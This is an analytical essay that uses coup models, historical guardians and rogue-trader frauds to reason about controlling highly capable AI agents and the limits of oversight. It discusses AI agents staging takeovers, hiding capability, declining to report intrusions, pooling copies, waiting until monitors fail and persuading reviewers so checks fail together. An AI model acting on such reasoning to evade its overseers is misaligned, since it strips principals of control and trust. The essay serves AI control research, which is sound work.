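In their model, the ruler picks a general of competence θ and gives him military resources *m*. He then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. The ruler's own competence and resources both count as 1, so θ is the capability gap written as a ratio, and the product θ*m* is a simple measure of the general's power. His coup succeeds with probability

θ*m* / (θ*m* + 1)

A guardian as powerful as the ruler's defences has an even chance of winning, and one three times as powerful wins three times in four.

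The ruler's enemies remain after a coup. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and Israel remained its main opponent throughout. So whoever holds power afterwards faces an outside threat of size *T*, and the general beats it with probability θ*m*/(θ*m* + *T*). Ruling in his own right is worth 1 to him, serving a ruler who survives is worth *b*, and death or prison is worth 0. Attempting a coup subtracts *c* from these values, whether or not it succeeds.

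If he stays loyal, he gets *b* as long as he beats the threat. If he rebels, he has to beat first the ruler and then the threat, and he pays *c* in any case. He therefore stays loyal when

*b* × θ*m*/(θ*m* + *T*) ≥ [θ*m*/(θ*m* + 1)] × [θ*m*/(θ*m* + *T*)] − *c*

Multiplying both sides by θ*m* + *T* gives

*b*θ*m* ≥ θ*m* × [θ*m*/(θ*m* + 1)] − *c*(θ*m* + *T*)

Now put *cT* alone on one side and divide by *c*:

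*T* ≥ (θ*m*/*c*) × [θ*m*/(θ*m* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

The term in square brackets compares the general's chance of winning a coup with what he gives up by trying. If the bracketed term is zero or negative, he is loyal even in complete peace. If it is positive, only a large enough threat keeps him loyal. A threat does this because it makes both ruling and serving less likely to last, while what he loses by staging the coup itself stays the same.

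### More ability, fewer soldiers

If *b* = 0.5, loyal service is worth half as much as ruling. If *c* = 0.1 as well and there is no outside threat, the general is loyal only while his chance of winning a coup is at most 60%, so θ*m* can't exceed 1.5. A general of competence 3 can therefore have resources of at most 0.5, and one ten times as competent can have at most a tenth of that, 0.05.

At θ*m* = 3, the general would win a coup 75% of the time, and he stays loyal only if the threat is at least 10 × 3 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 4.5. He survives a threat of that size 40% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to him, and a coup is worth the same, 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2.

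| General's power (θ*m*) | Chance of winning a coup | Smallest threat that keeps him loyal | His chance of beating that threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 4.5 | 40% |
| 30 | 97% | 110 | 21% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 1,190 | 20% |

The last column shows that a ruler who relies on a common enemy to keep her general loyal needs a greater threat as his power grows, until he would lose to the enemy about four times in five. The exact limit on his chance of winning is *c*/(1 − *b*). She would be safe from her general but would probably fall to the enemy. The only other way to keep a general of unlimited power loyal is to make *b* + *c* at least 1, for instance through a bargain that makes serving worth nearly as much as ruling.

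The ruler controls a strong general mainly by limiting his resources. McMahon and Slantchev prove that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always limit them enough to prevent a coup, and that she should hire the ablest general available, because she pays for soldiers but not for competence. For example, a general of competence 3 with resources of 1 has a power of 3. A general of competence 30 with resources of 0.1 has the same power and costs a tenth as much.

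Whenever fear of a coup limits how much power a ruler can give a general, she has to hold an abler general to the same power as a less able one. Both then have the same chance against the enemy, so the abler general gives her a cheaper defence but not a better one. A principal who controlled a superintelligence this way would give up most of the reason for building it.

A ruler can avoid this problem if some resources help the guardian do its job but not stage a coup. McMahon and Slantchev assume that all resources serve both purposes equally, but they admit that submarines and fighter jets are less useful for seizing a capital than for fighting a foreign enemy. Least privilege for AI agents depends on the same distinction. An agent can write software in a sandbox with test data, where it has very little it could use to take over.

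The cuts also have to be more exact as the gap widens. The ruler can allow a general of competence 1,000 only 0.0015 in resources, or 0.15% of what she keeps for her own defence. If he secretly obtains another 0.0015, his power doubles to 3 and a coup becomes worth 0.65 to him, against 0.5 for loyalty. The same theft by a general of competence 1 would make almost no difference. In the formula, access restriction works at any level of capability, but the margin for error shrinks in proportion to the agent's ability.

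### Viziers who know too much

Many scholars believe that dictators deliberately choose loyal but mediocre subordinates. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why this might be rational. In its model, the vizier, or chief minister, betrays the ruler by letting somebody else's plot succeed, not by leading an army against her, and a competent vizier is better at telling which plotters are dangerous.

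For example, suppose that with the vizier's help, half of all plotters would succeed 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. The vizier is sure to receive 1 if he stays loyal. If he joins a plot, he receives a bribe if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A vizier who can't tell the plotters apart sees an even chance of success, so he wants a bribe of at least 2. One who can tell them apart will join a strong plotter for about 1.11, but would want 10 from a weak one. Better information therefore makes him easier to bribe when the plot is likely to succeed, which is when the ruler most needs his loyalty. It makes him harder to bribe only when the plot would probably fail even with his help.

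Egorov and Sonin concluded that rulers choose less competent guardians to avoid betrayal, and that weak and vulnerable rulers do so most. A weak ruler can't make up for her weakness with harsh penalties, because she can punish a traitor only if she survives the plot. One of the two economists called their work a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

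The two papers give opposite advice about hiring largely because they mean different things by competence. McMahon and Slantchev mean skill at fighting, which a ruler can offset by handing over fewer tanks. Egorov and Sonin mean skill at judging who will win, and a ruler can't limit what a minister notices. McMahon and Slantchev object that an incompetent vizier would presumably also be worse at defeating enemies, so the ruler would lose her throne even though she saved on his wages. This is a good objection when the job is to win battles, but it has less force for a spymaster, whose whole job is judgment.

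An AI agent would probably have both kinds of competence. Its principal could withhold passwords and money, as the ruler withholds soldiers, but an agent that reads a company's correspondence to be useful will also learn which employees are careless.

A newer model reaches a conclusion between these two, that rulers choose deputies who are neither too able nor too useless. The political scientist Gehlbach describes this work, done with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. In the model, a deputy who seizes power becomes the next ruler and has the same problem of whom to trust. Able deputies are more tempted by a coup partly because they would be better at preventing the next one, according to the abstract in *Models of Autocracy* (2026), a conference session of the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics. Gehlbach's example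 of a ruler's choice is Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent but less able than Trotsky.

The more capable a ruler is, the more capable a deputy she can profitably employ. Kemal Atatürk, who was extremely capable, relied for years on the equally capable İsmet İnönü. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. According to Gehlbach, an incompetent ruler does best alone, because the share of the spoils needed to keep a deputy from rebelling would exceed what the deputy brought in. If this carries over to AI, people whose own abilities stay about the same would eventually be better off not using the most capable systems, unless they had trustworthy AI to help monitor those systems.

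### When only the general knows the danger

Hundreds of coups have happened, despite the proof that a well-informed ruler never suffers one. McMahon and Slantchev explain this by arguing that rulers are often badly informed. A general usually knows more about the enemy threat than the ruler does, because assessing it is his job.

With the same *b* and *c* as before, suppose the threat is either 1 or 4.5 and only the general knows which. If the ruler gives him enough resources for a power of 3, he is loyal against the large threat. Against the small one, loyalty is worth about 0.38 to him and a coup about 0.46, so he rebels. To ensure his loyalty in both cases, she has to hold his power to just under 1.9. His chance of beating the large threat then falls from 40% to about 30%.

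A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small will keep the general too weak for a coup and may be overrun. A ruler who is fairly sure the threat is large will arm the general and accept some risk of a coup. In this version, coups result from the ruler's uncertainty about the danger and would disappear if she knew what the general knows. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups should be most common after long periods of peace, when nothing forces the ruler and general to agree about the threat, and rarest in long wars. They cite studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, though those studies offer other explanations, such as officers at the front having less opportunity to plot.

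A company that uses an AI to defend its network is in much the same position as this ruler. The company hears about most attacks from the AI, and it will grant the AI more access when the attacks sound more serious.

### Standing aside

A general can also be disloyal by declining to put down an uprising or rebellion. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear this from a competent army more than they fear a coup, because such an army often survives a change of regime intact and so has little reason to save the old regime.

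This makes McMahon and Slantchev's formula much less reassuring, because the formula assumes that a general whose side loses to the outside threat always ends up with nothing. Suppose he again has a power of 3, and the rebels promise to keep him in his post, which is worth 0.3 to him. Against a threat of 4.5, fighting for the ruler is worth 0.2, so he steps aside. If the threat rises to 27, he has a 10% chance of winning and loyalty is worth only 0.05. The larger threat makes a coup less attractive, as McMahon and Slantchev say, but it also makes desertion more attractive. Egypt's army let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011, and its command survived the revolution intact.

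Paine finds that a competent army will fight hard only against radicals who threaten the whole elite, including the army's own officers. If the rebels intend to kill the generals, the generals gain nothing by standing aside, so their interests match the ruler's. Dictators put competence first only in these narrow circumstances.

For AI, this second kind of disloyalty may be harder to control. A system that guards other systems could betray its principal without seizing anything. It could fail to report one intrusion, and the principal would have trouble telling this from an honest mistake. Because failing to act takes no resources, cutting the system's resources doesn't help much.

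### How often guardians rebel

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding conspiracies, 54% of attempts succeeded. The political scientists Powell and Thyne define coup attempts more narrowly, as illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting leader. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The dissertation website *coups and regimes*, which uses their data, lists 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). Of those attempts, 245 succeeded.

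That is about one attempt per country every 25 years and one success every 50. A control with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.98^30). Countries differ a great deal from this average. Bolivia had 23 attempts, while many rich democracies had none. In dictatorships, coups are the usual way rulers are removed outside the rules. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of such removals between 1945 and 2002.

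These figures understate the downsides of controlling an army, because some rulers avoid coups by keeping their armies too weak to fight well. Muammar Gaddafi, who had himself taken power in a coup, deliberately weakened Libya's army during his 42 years in charge. Withholding resources can also anger the army. Malian soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012, complaining that he hadn't given them the means to fight a Tuareg rebellion. The formula has no term for resentment, so it treats a general with fewer weapons as safer.

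The counts also provide very little evidence about large capability gaps. Most coup leaders were probably no cleverer than the presidents they removed, and many were junior or middle-ranking officers whom the president had never chosen for any post. They succeeded because they commanded soldiers near the capital. Coups are good evidence that an agent of ordinary ability is dangerous when its principal has given it enough power, but we would need other evidence to judge how dangerous a brilliant agent with almost no power would be.

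### Saddam's generals and Stalin's police

Saddam Hussein's army is a test of whether dictators prefer mediocre officers. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, many of its commanders were party loyalists who fought badly. McMahon and Slantchev argue that Saddam mistakenly believed a good member of his Baath Party would also be a good soldier. During the war, he replaced commanders who failed with better ones, still mostly from groups close to the regime, and the army improved.

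The two theories predict different things about what Saddam would do when the war with Iran ended in 1988. He would get rid of his able generals if he had tolerated them only because of the war, but keep them if a ruler always wants the ablest. McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 people besides Saddam who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. Two or three years later, eleven held the same position and eight had been promoted. Two had retired, one had died in combat and one in an accident, and four could not be found. Even if Saddam had purged those four, he kept 19 of the 25 who had not died in combat or an accident, or 76%.

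This is reasonable evidence against the view that Saddam wanted fools, but it comes from one ruler and a small group, and he could keep a general's name on the list without trusting him with troops. The accident was presumably the 1989 helicopter crash that killed Adnan Khairallah, the popular defence minister. Many people suspected Saddam of arranging it.

Stalin did the opposite with his army. In 1937 and 1938 he had three of his five marshals arrested, including Mikhail Tukhachevsky, perhaps the most capable, and dismissed or arrested tens of thousands of other officers. The army then fought badly against Finland in 1939 and Germany in 1941. Stalin lowered θ while *m* kept growing, since the army gained men and tanks throughout these years. The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model would have done the reverse. Egorov and Sonin would expect a frightened ruler to give up competence in this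 way, although Stalin was not a weak ruler.

Stalin's secret police are a harder case for their theory. The police chiefs knew more about plots than anybody in the country and could arrest almost anyone, yet none of them overthrew him. Stalin dismissed Genrikh Yagoda in 1936 and had him shot two years later. He removed Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, in 1938 and had him shot in 1940. The third chief, Lavrenty Beria, gave up the post around the end of 1945 but stayed in the leadership. He took back the interior ministry only after Stalin died in March 1953, and that June his colleagues had to bring in army officers to arrest him.

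A ruler can control a very well-informed and dangerous agent for decades. Stalin managed it partly because he was at least as good at intrigue as his policemen, so any capability gap favoured him. He also relied on their subordinates. Yezhov had power only as long as thousands of officers obeyed him, and they obeyed his replacement once Stalin named one.

### Soldiers raised to be loyal

Some rulers tried to avoid the problem by shaping the guardian from childhood. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from distant peoples, converted them, trained them as soldiers and usually freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks in Arabic, had no local families or estates to defend, and they owed their position to the master who had raised them. The method therefore shaped their motives and also left them with few allies.

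Military slavery produced excellent troops, but they did not always obey. The caliphs in Iraq were among the first rulers to depend on slave soldiers, and in 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Three of the next four caliphs had died violently by 870. The Ottoman sultans did much better with the Janissaries, whom they took as boys from Christian families in the Balkans. The corps was founded in the late fourteenth century and often rioted for pay, but it did not kill a sultan until 1622.

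The best-known case is Egypt, where Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large regiment of mamluks in the 1240s. He died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was invading. The mamluks fought on for his dynasty and helped defeat the crusaders and capture Louis in April 1250. Less than a month later they murdered al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, who had been giving important posts to his own followers. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

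McMahon and Slantchev's formula fits this sequence well. The regiment stayed loyal while *T* was large, and rebelled when the threat had gone and the new sultan was lowering *b*. The sequence also shows a weakness they acknowledge, which is that their model ends once somebody has faced the threat. A real ruler still has to deal with the army she built to meet it. These men had also learned to be loyal to al-Salih himself, and that loyalty didn't pass to his son with the throne.

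AI developers have more control over a guardian's upbringing than any sultan had. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training language-model agents to protect their principals' interests when other parties are trying to get information out of them. This training did not lower the agents' scores in mathematics or in understanding stories, while training them only on mathematics and stories barely made them more loyal. So the dictator's trade-off between loyalty and competence may not exist when a developer can train for both. But the agents in these experiments were learning to keep confidences from an opponent, and none of them could gain a country by changing sides. Turanshah's soldiers had also passed every test of loyalty up to the spring of 1250.

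### A general who can be copied

Several parts of these models apply to AI with little change. An AI's capability and resources multiply each other, so its principal can offset one by withholding the other. An AI that knows more about the danger than its principal can make the principal misjudge how much power to grant it. Even an AI that can't take over can decline to defend its principal.

An outside threat is less useful for keeping an AI loyal than for keeping a general loyal. A foreign army endangers the general as much as the ruler, and he would still have to face it if he seized power. An AI would have no reason to fear a famine or an epidemic among people, and might even prefer them to be distracted by one. A rival AI is the kind of enemy most likely to threaten both the ruler and the AI.

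Mortality matters because the formula assumes a defeated general gets nothing. If a copy of an AI agent would survive a failed coup, failure might still be worth 0.2 to the agent. In peacetime, with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agent would then stay loyal only while its chance of winning is at most 50%, down from 60%. The largest safe value of θ*m* falls from 1.5 to 1, so the principal has to cut the agent's resources by a third. An agent that doesn't age can also wait for a better moment, whereas a sixty-year-old general has few chances left. However, developers replace their models every few months, so a particular model may have less time than a general.

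The ruler in the model has only one general to limit, but a principal may have a hundred copies of the same AI, each with a harmless power of 0.015. Together they have 1.5, the most that is safe in peacetime, so the limit has to cover all the power the copies could pool. Identical copies might find pooling easier than human plotters, who have to recruit others in secret and risk that any recruit will back out or inform on them. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that these difficulties may be why the enormous armies of the Soviet Union and China stayed out of politics.

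The least realistic assumption for AI is that competence, θ, is fixed and visible to the ruler. Saddam misjudged his officers until he learned otherwise in the war, and an AI may have a reason to hide what it can do. Its competence may also grow after it has received its resources. If an agent starts with a competence of 1.5 and resources of 1, which is only just safe in peacetime, and its competence doubles every year, the ruler has to halve its resources every year to stay safe. After five years, the agent can have at most a thirty-second of its original resources. Commercial pressure makes such cuts harder, because an agent that has become twice as good is usually given more to do.

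Taking resources back is also more dangerous than never granting them. In the model, the ruler sets *m* before the general decides, so the general never has to fear a cut. A general whose competence has just doubled, and who expects to lose half his troops next year, has more power now than he will have later, so he has a good reason to use it at once. In Uganda, Milton Obote grew afraid of his army commander, Idi Amin, and demoted him. Amin overthrew Obote in January 1971.

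## Can overseers judge an agent that knows more than they do?

A ruler who misjudges her general can at least recognise the threat when tanks appear outside the palace. Someone overseeing a very capable AI could read every line of its work and still not notice that some of it was meant to harm her.

The chance of being caught, *d* in the compliance condition, therefore has two parts. Let *p* be the chance that the principal looks at a given piece of misconduct, and *s* the chance that she recognises it when she looks. Then *d* is *p* times *s*, and the agent obeys when

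*ps* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *P*)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is 20%. A principal who recognises 90% of the misconduct she looks at needs to check about 22% of the time. If she recognises only 25% of it, she needs to check 80% of the time. If she recognises only 10%, even constant checking isn't enough, and she would have to raise the penalty to 9.

A principal with enough money can usually raise *p* by hiring more inspectors or having software read everything. She can raise *s* only by finding someone who understands the work, and such people are harder to find as the agent becomes more capable. So it matters a lot how quickly *s* falls as the capability gap grows.

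### Work that is easier to check than to do

Most people would need a long time to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check in a minute that 83 and 97 do. When answers are this much easier to check than to find, an overseer can be much less capable than the agent and still catch every wrong answer.

In 2026 mathematicians used this method on a huge scale. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it.

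In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only line they wrote was the statement of the theorem. Two independent checking programs also accepted the proof. People can be confident in the proof without reading its roughly 13 million lines if they understand the theorem's statement and trust the checker.

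Overseers have good reason to trust Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proofs, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Bugs do occur, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a nonsensical proof look valid until somebody listed its assumptions. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge says the proof would be far too long for any human to check. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

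Human reviewers do worse than this even when they are as able as the author. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's AI agents turned it into checked code in 24 days. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they found 34 major logical errors in the process. One was a false claim in a 1986 proof on which the classification depended. It had been in print for 40 years, although the field's readers were about as capable as its authors. The agents then worked with two mathematicians to fix the proof, and the theorem still holds.

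### What a proof checker can't judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted. This was easy for Fermat's theorem, because a standard library of mathematics already contained the statement, and a program confirmed that it matched the one in the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that the Yang–Mills equations, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, are mathematically sound. This is the first half of a famous open problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said they were satisfied 15 days later, after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page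 proof in ordinary language. They could accept the result because they understood the problem, and experts had already agreed on an official statement of it.

The same approach works for some tasks outside mathematics. Engineers use it to confirm that chip designs work, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions French researchers who used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. In these cases somebody can say exactly, in advance, what a correct result is, which nobody can do for a merger, a prison sentence or a foreign policy. If an AI draws up a five-year strategy for a company, the chief executive may need five years to find out whether it was good, and even then won't know how another strategy would have turned out.

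A checker also judges only the finished product, but misconduct often happens while the agent is making it. A correct proof is no evidence that the agent didn't copy confidential files while writing it. So *s* can be almost 1 for submitting a false proof and almost 0 for every other offence.

A flaw that is easy to confirm may be hard to find. An expert who is shown a mistake on page 9,000 of a 15,000-page document might confirm it in an afternoon, but would have to read the whole document to rule out mistakes. Some researchers therefore want a second AI to point out flaws in the first one's work, so that the overseer only has to confirm them.

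### Games against stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested that idea and three others by having language models play games against each other. In each game, one side tries to defeat oversight and the other, usually less capable, tries to prevent that. They measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

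These are Elo scores, the kind that chess players use. If an overseer has a score of *G* in a game and its opponent has *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer that trails its opponent by 400 points wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave every model two further scores for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and worked out how each score rose with the model's general capability.

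The first test used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop between 17 and 20, which leaves 21 within reach. A player who reaches 1, 6 or 11 can also force a win. The weakest models played badly, and scores rose with general capability until models found this strategy, after which extra capability made no difference. If overseeing an agent were a game of this kind, an overseer who had learned the best strategy could do as well as an agent of any intelligence.

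The four oversight games were more complicated. The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success when its general capability is 400 points below the agent's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater capability on the opponent | Overseer's success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers have to find the one player who is secretly killing them | Helps, but less than it helps overseers | 13.5% |
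| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Helps more than it helps overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Almost none | 9.4% |

If these were values of *s*, only Debate would pass the 20% threshold, and that result is much worse than it looks. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. If that judge had to decide whether agents were guilty, it would catch half of all misconduct but also convict half of all honest agents. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, misconduct would bring an agent −1.5 on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4) and honesty would bring it −2 (−0.5 × 4), so the agent would do better by misbehaving. Overseers therefore have to recognise innocence as well as guilt, a requirement that the compliance condition leaves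 out.

The other three figures are probably too pessimistic as estimates of *s*. The 14 models had general scores from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines beyond the data to estimate results for a gap of 400. In the actual coding games, even the strongest opponents rarely won much more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable models did better mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those written by less capable models. So *s* hardly fell in this game as the opponent improved, although the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

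Debate and Wargames are also mildly encouraging. In both, a more capable overseer did better, while a more capable opponent gained almost nothing, so the overseer's ability mattered more than the size of the gap between them. But Wargames was a role-play in which another model decided what happened, so an AI that described an escape convincingly may not be able to carry one out.

All these results come from models available in early 2025 that researchers had told to misbehave. Newer evidence comes from much more capable models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct by frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

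### Chains of overseers

Carlsmith proposes building trust in stages, with each system that passes its check overseeing the next. Engels and colleagues also calculated when this would help.

The answer depends on which side would win if both were equally capable. The table compares two games, one in which the overseer would have an 800-point advantage at equal capability and one that favours neither side. It assumes that the agent is 800 points more capable than the overseer, and that each point of general capability adds one point to either side's strength in the game.

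| Game | One step of 800 points | Two steps of 400 | Four steps of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the overseer by 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| Favours neither side | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

In the first game, splitting the gap in two leaves the overseer 400 points ahead at each step, so it wins each step about 91% of the time and both about 83% of the time. In the second game it is 400 points behind at each step, so it wins each about 9% of the time and both less than 1% of the time. A chain lets good oversight work across a larger gap but makes poor oversight worse. Engels and colleagues found that a single step appears to be best when the game favours the opponent.

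Even with a chain that uses the best number of steps for each game, an overseer facing a 400-point gap would fail more than 85% of the time in three of the four games. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely to be true of Carlsmith's stages.

Oversight also has to keep succeeding. If each round has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 rounds, or just under six years at one round a month. Engels and colleagues call this period the control half-life. A principal can lengthen it by making each round safer or by deploying new systems less often.

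### Traders who knew more than their managers

Banks have long supervised people who know their own work better than their managers do, and some of the failures are well documented. In 1992 the London bank Barings sent Nick Leeson to Singapore, where he ended up running both futures trading and the office that recorded the trades. From that July he hid losses in an account his superiors didn't know about. They thought he was profiting from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which is a low-risk business. For 1994 he reported a profit of about £28 million, but his hidden losses had by then reached £208 million.

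Barings' internal auditors visited its Singapore office in the summer of 1994. They warned that Nick Leeson could override the controls because he ran both the front and back offices, and recommended that he give up one of them. He still ran both in February 1995, when the bank collapsed with losses of £827 million. By then the London office had sent Singapore about £740 million without establishing what the money was for. A manager who understood the business would have asked why low-risk trades made so much profit and needed so much cash.

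Jérôme Kerviel of the French bank Société Générale had worked in an office that processed trades before he became a trader in 2005, so he knew which checks to expect. He was supposed to balance every bet with an opposite one, but he recorded fake trades to make it look as if he had. By January 2008 his real bets came to about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing them.

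The bank's investigators later counted about 75 alerts about Kerviel's trading. Staff usually asked him for an explanation and accepted what he told them. The manager who took over his desk in 2007 had never been a trader. If each alert had independently carried a 5% chance of exposing him, his chance of escaping detection would have been only about 2% (0.95^75). So either each enquiry had almost no chance of exposing him, or they all failed for the same reason. The second seems likelier because they all relied on his own account. Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing. If he is right, the bank recognised the misconduct and chose to tolerate it.

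Staff who dismiss a real alarm are easy to judge too harshly, because most of the alarms they see can be false. Suppose one trader in a thousand is dishonest, and an alarm goes off for 90% of dishonest traders and 5% of honest ones. Among a thousand traders, it will go off for about 50 honest ones and probably for the dishonest one, so about 98% of the alarms are false. People who deal with such alarms all day learn to expect an innocent explanation.

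Leeson and Kerviel each went undetected for about two and a half years. Toshihide Iguchi, at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, hid losses that grew to $1.1 billion over 11 years, and the bank found out in 1995 only because he confessed. These cases probably understate how long such frauds last, because someone who wins back his losses and stops never appears in the record.

These men had an advantage over their managers because they knew details that the managers didn't and supplied the records that everyone else relied on. None of them was far more capable than his managers. Leeson had failed mathematics at school, and he lost enormous sums on his bets. An AI that writes the reports on its own work would have the same advantage over its overseers long before it became a superintelligence.

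The check that finally exposed Kerviel required little understanding of his trades. Staff asked a firm that was supposed to be on the other side of some of them, and it knew nothing about them. A similar check could have caught Bernard Madoff, who for years took clients' money, claimed to invest it and paid earlier clients with later clients' money. The American securities regulator received detailed complaints about him and examined his business several times before he confessed in December 2008. Its inspector general later found that a simple enquiry to an outside party could have revealed that he wasn't making the trades he claimed.

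Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, had recognized Madoff's fraud years earlier because he knew enough about the claimed strategy to see that it couldn't produce such steady returns. Principals who oversee a superintelligence won't be able to hire anyone like Markopolos, since no human expert would know the work better than the system. They could still check the system's account of its actions against records kept by outsiders, if the system can't alter those records. This would expose a trade that never happened, but it wouldn't show whether the system had made a real trade for reasons of its own.

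## Do several checks together hold where each alone would fail?

Société Générale finally exposed Kerviel by asking someone who didn't depend on his word. Institutions that look after money, weapons or political power use the same idea more systematically. They assume any check will sometimes fail, so they combine several, hoping they won't all fail at once.

### Ways to require more than one failure

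Under the US Constitution, Congress makes the laws, the president carries them out and the courts judge cases. James Madison argued in 1788 that ambition would lead the people in each branch to defend its powers, so the arrangement didn't need them to be virtuous. In July 1974 all eight Supreme Court justices who took part in the case, including three whom President Richard Nixon had appointed, ordered him to hand over recordings of his White House conversations, and he resigned 16 days later.

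Firms separate duties among employees. If one orders goods and another approves the payment, a false invoice gets through only if the second is dishonest or careless too. Barings gave up this protection when it let Leeson record his own trades. Outside auditors add another check, and their careers don't depend on the managers who prepared the accounts.

The US armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may work on one alone, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second pair of officers in another centre. The rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

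### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a firm has three checks, and each misses 10% of offences. If they fail independently, all three miss the same offence 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose half of each check's misses have a single cause, such as a corrupt clerk who keeps the records that all three use. Then at least 5% of offences get past all three, and adding more checks that use the same records would not lower that figure below 5%.

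Let *c* be the chance of the shared failure, and *q* the chance that a check misses an offence when there is no shared failure. Then *n* checks all miss it with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

Here *c* is 5% and *q* is about 5.3% (0.05/0.95), so each check alone still misses 10%. Three checks together miss about 5.01%, fifty times as much as three independent ones. Seven more checks would reduce this only to 5.00%, while halving the chance that the clerk is corrupt would reduce it to about 2.5%, so a principal should usually spend money on reducing that chance rather than on adding checks.

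In the compliance condition, the difference matters most when the prize is large. With a penalty of 4, three independent checks deter an agent from misconduct worth less than about 4,000, while the linked checks deter it only from misconduct worth less than about 76. The lower limit is plenty for deterring expense fraud, but perhaps not for deterring an agent that could take over the firm.

These figures assume that the agent can't tell when the checks have failed. If it can, it will wait for a day when they have all failed and act then, with no chance of being caught. Suppose each day's failures are independent of those on other days. Three independent checks all fail on one day in 1,000, so the agent waits nearly three years on average. The linked checks all fail on one day in 20, so the average wait is about three weeks.

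### How an able agent can link the checks

A capable agent may be able to make several checks fail together, for example by persuading the reviewers. Suppose an argument for a bad plan has a 30% chance of convincing each of three reviewers. If they judge it independently, all three will approve the plan 2.7% of the time. If they meet and two of them defer to whoever speaks first, that rises to 30%.

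Persuasion can also weaken the two-person rule. If each of two officers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting to misuse a weapon, the chance that both will want to is one in a million. But if an officer who wants to misuse it has a one-in-ten chance of persuading the other, the risk rises to about one in 5,000.

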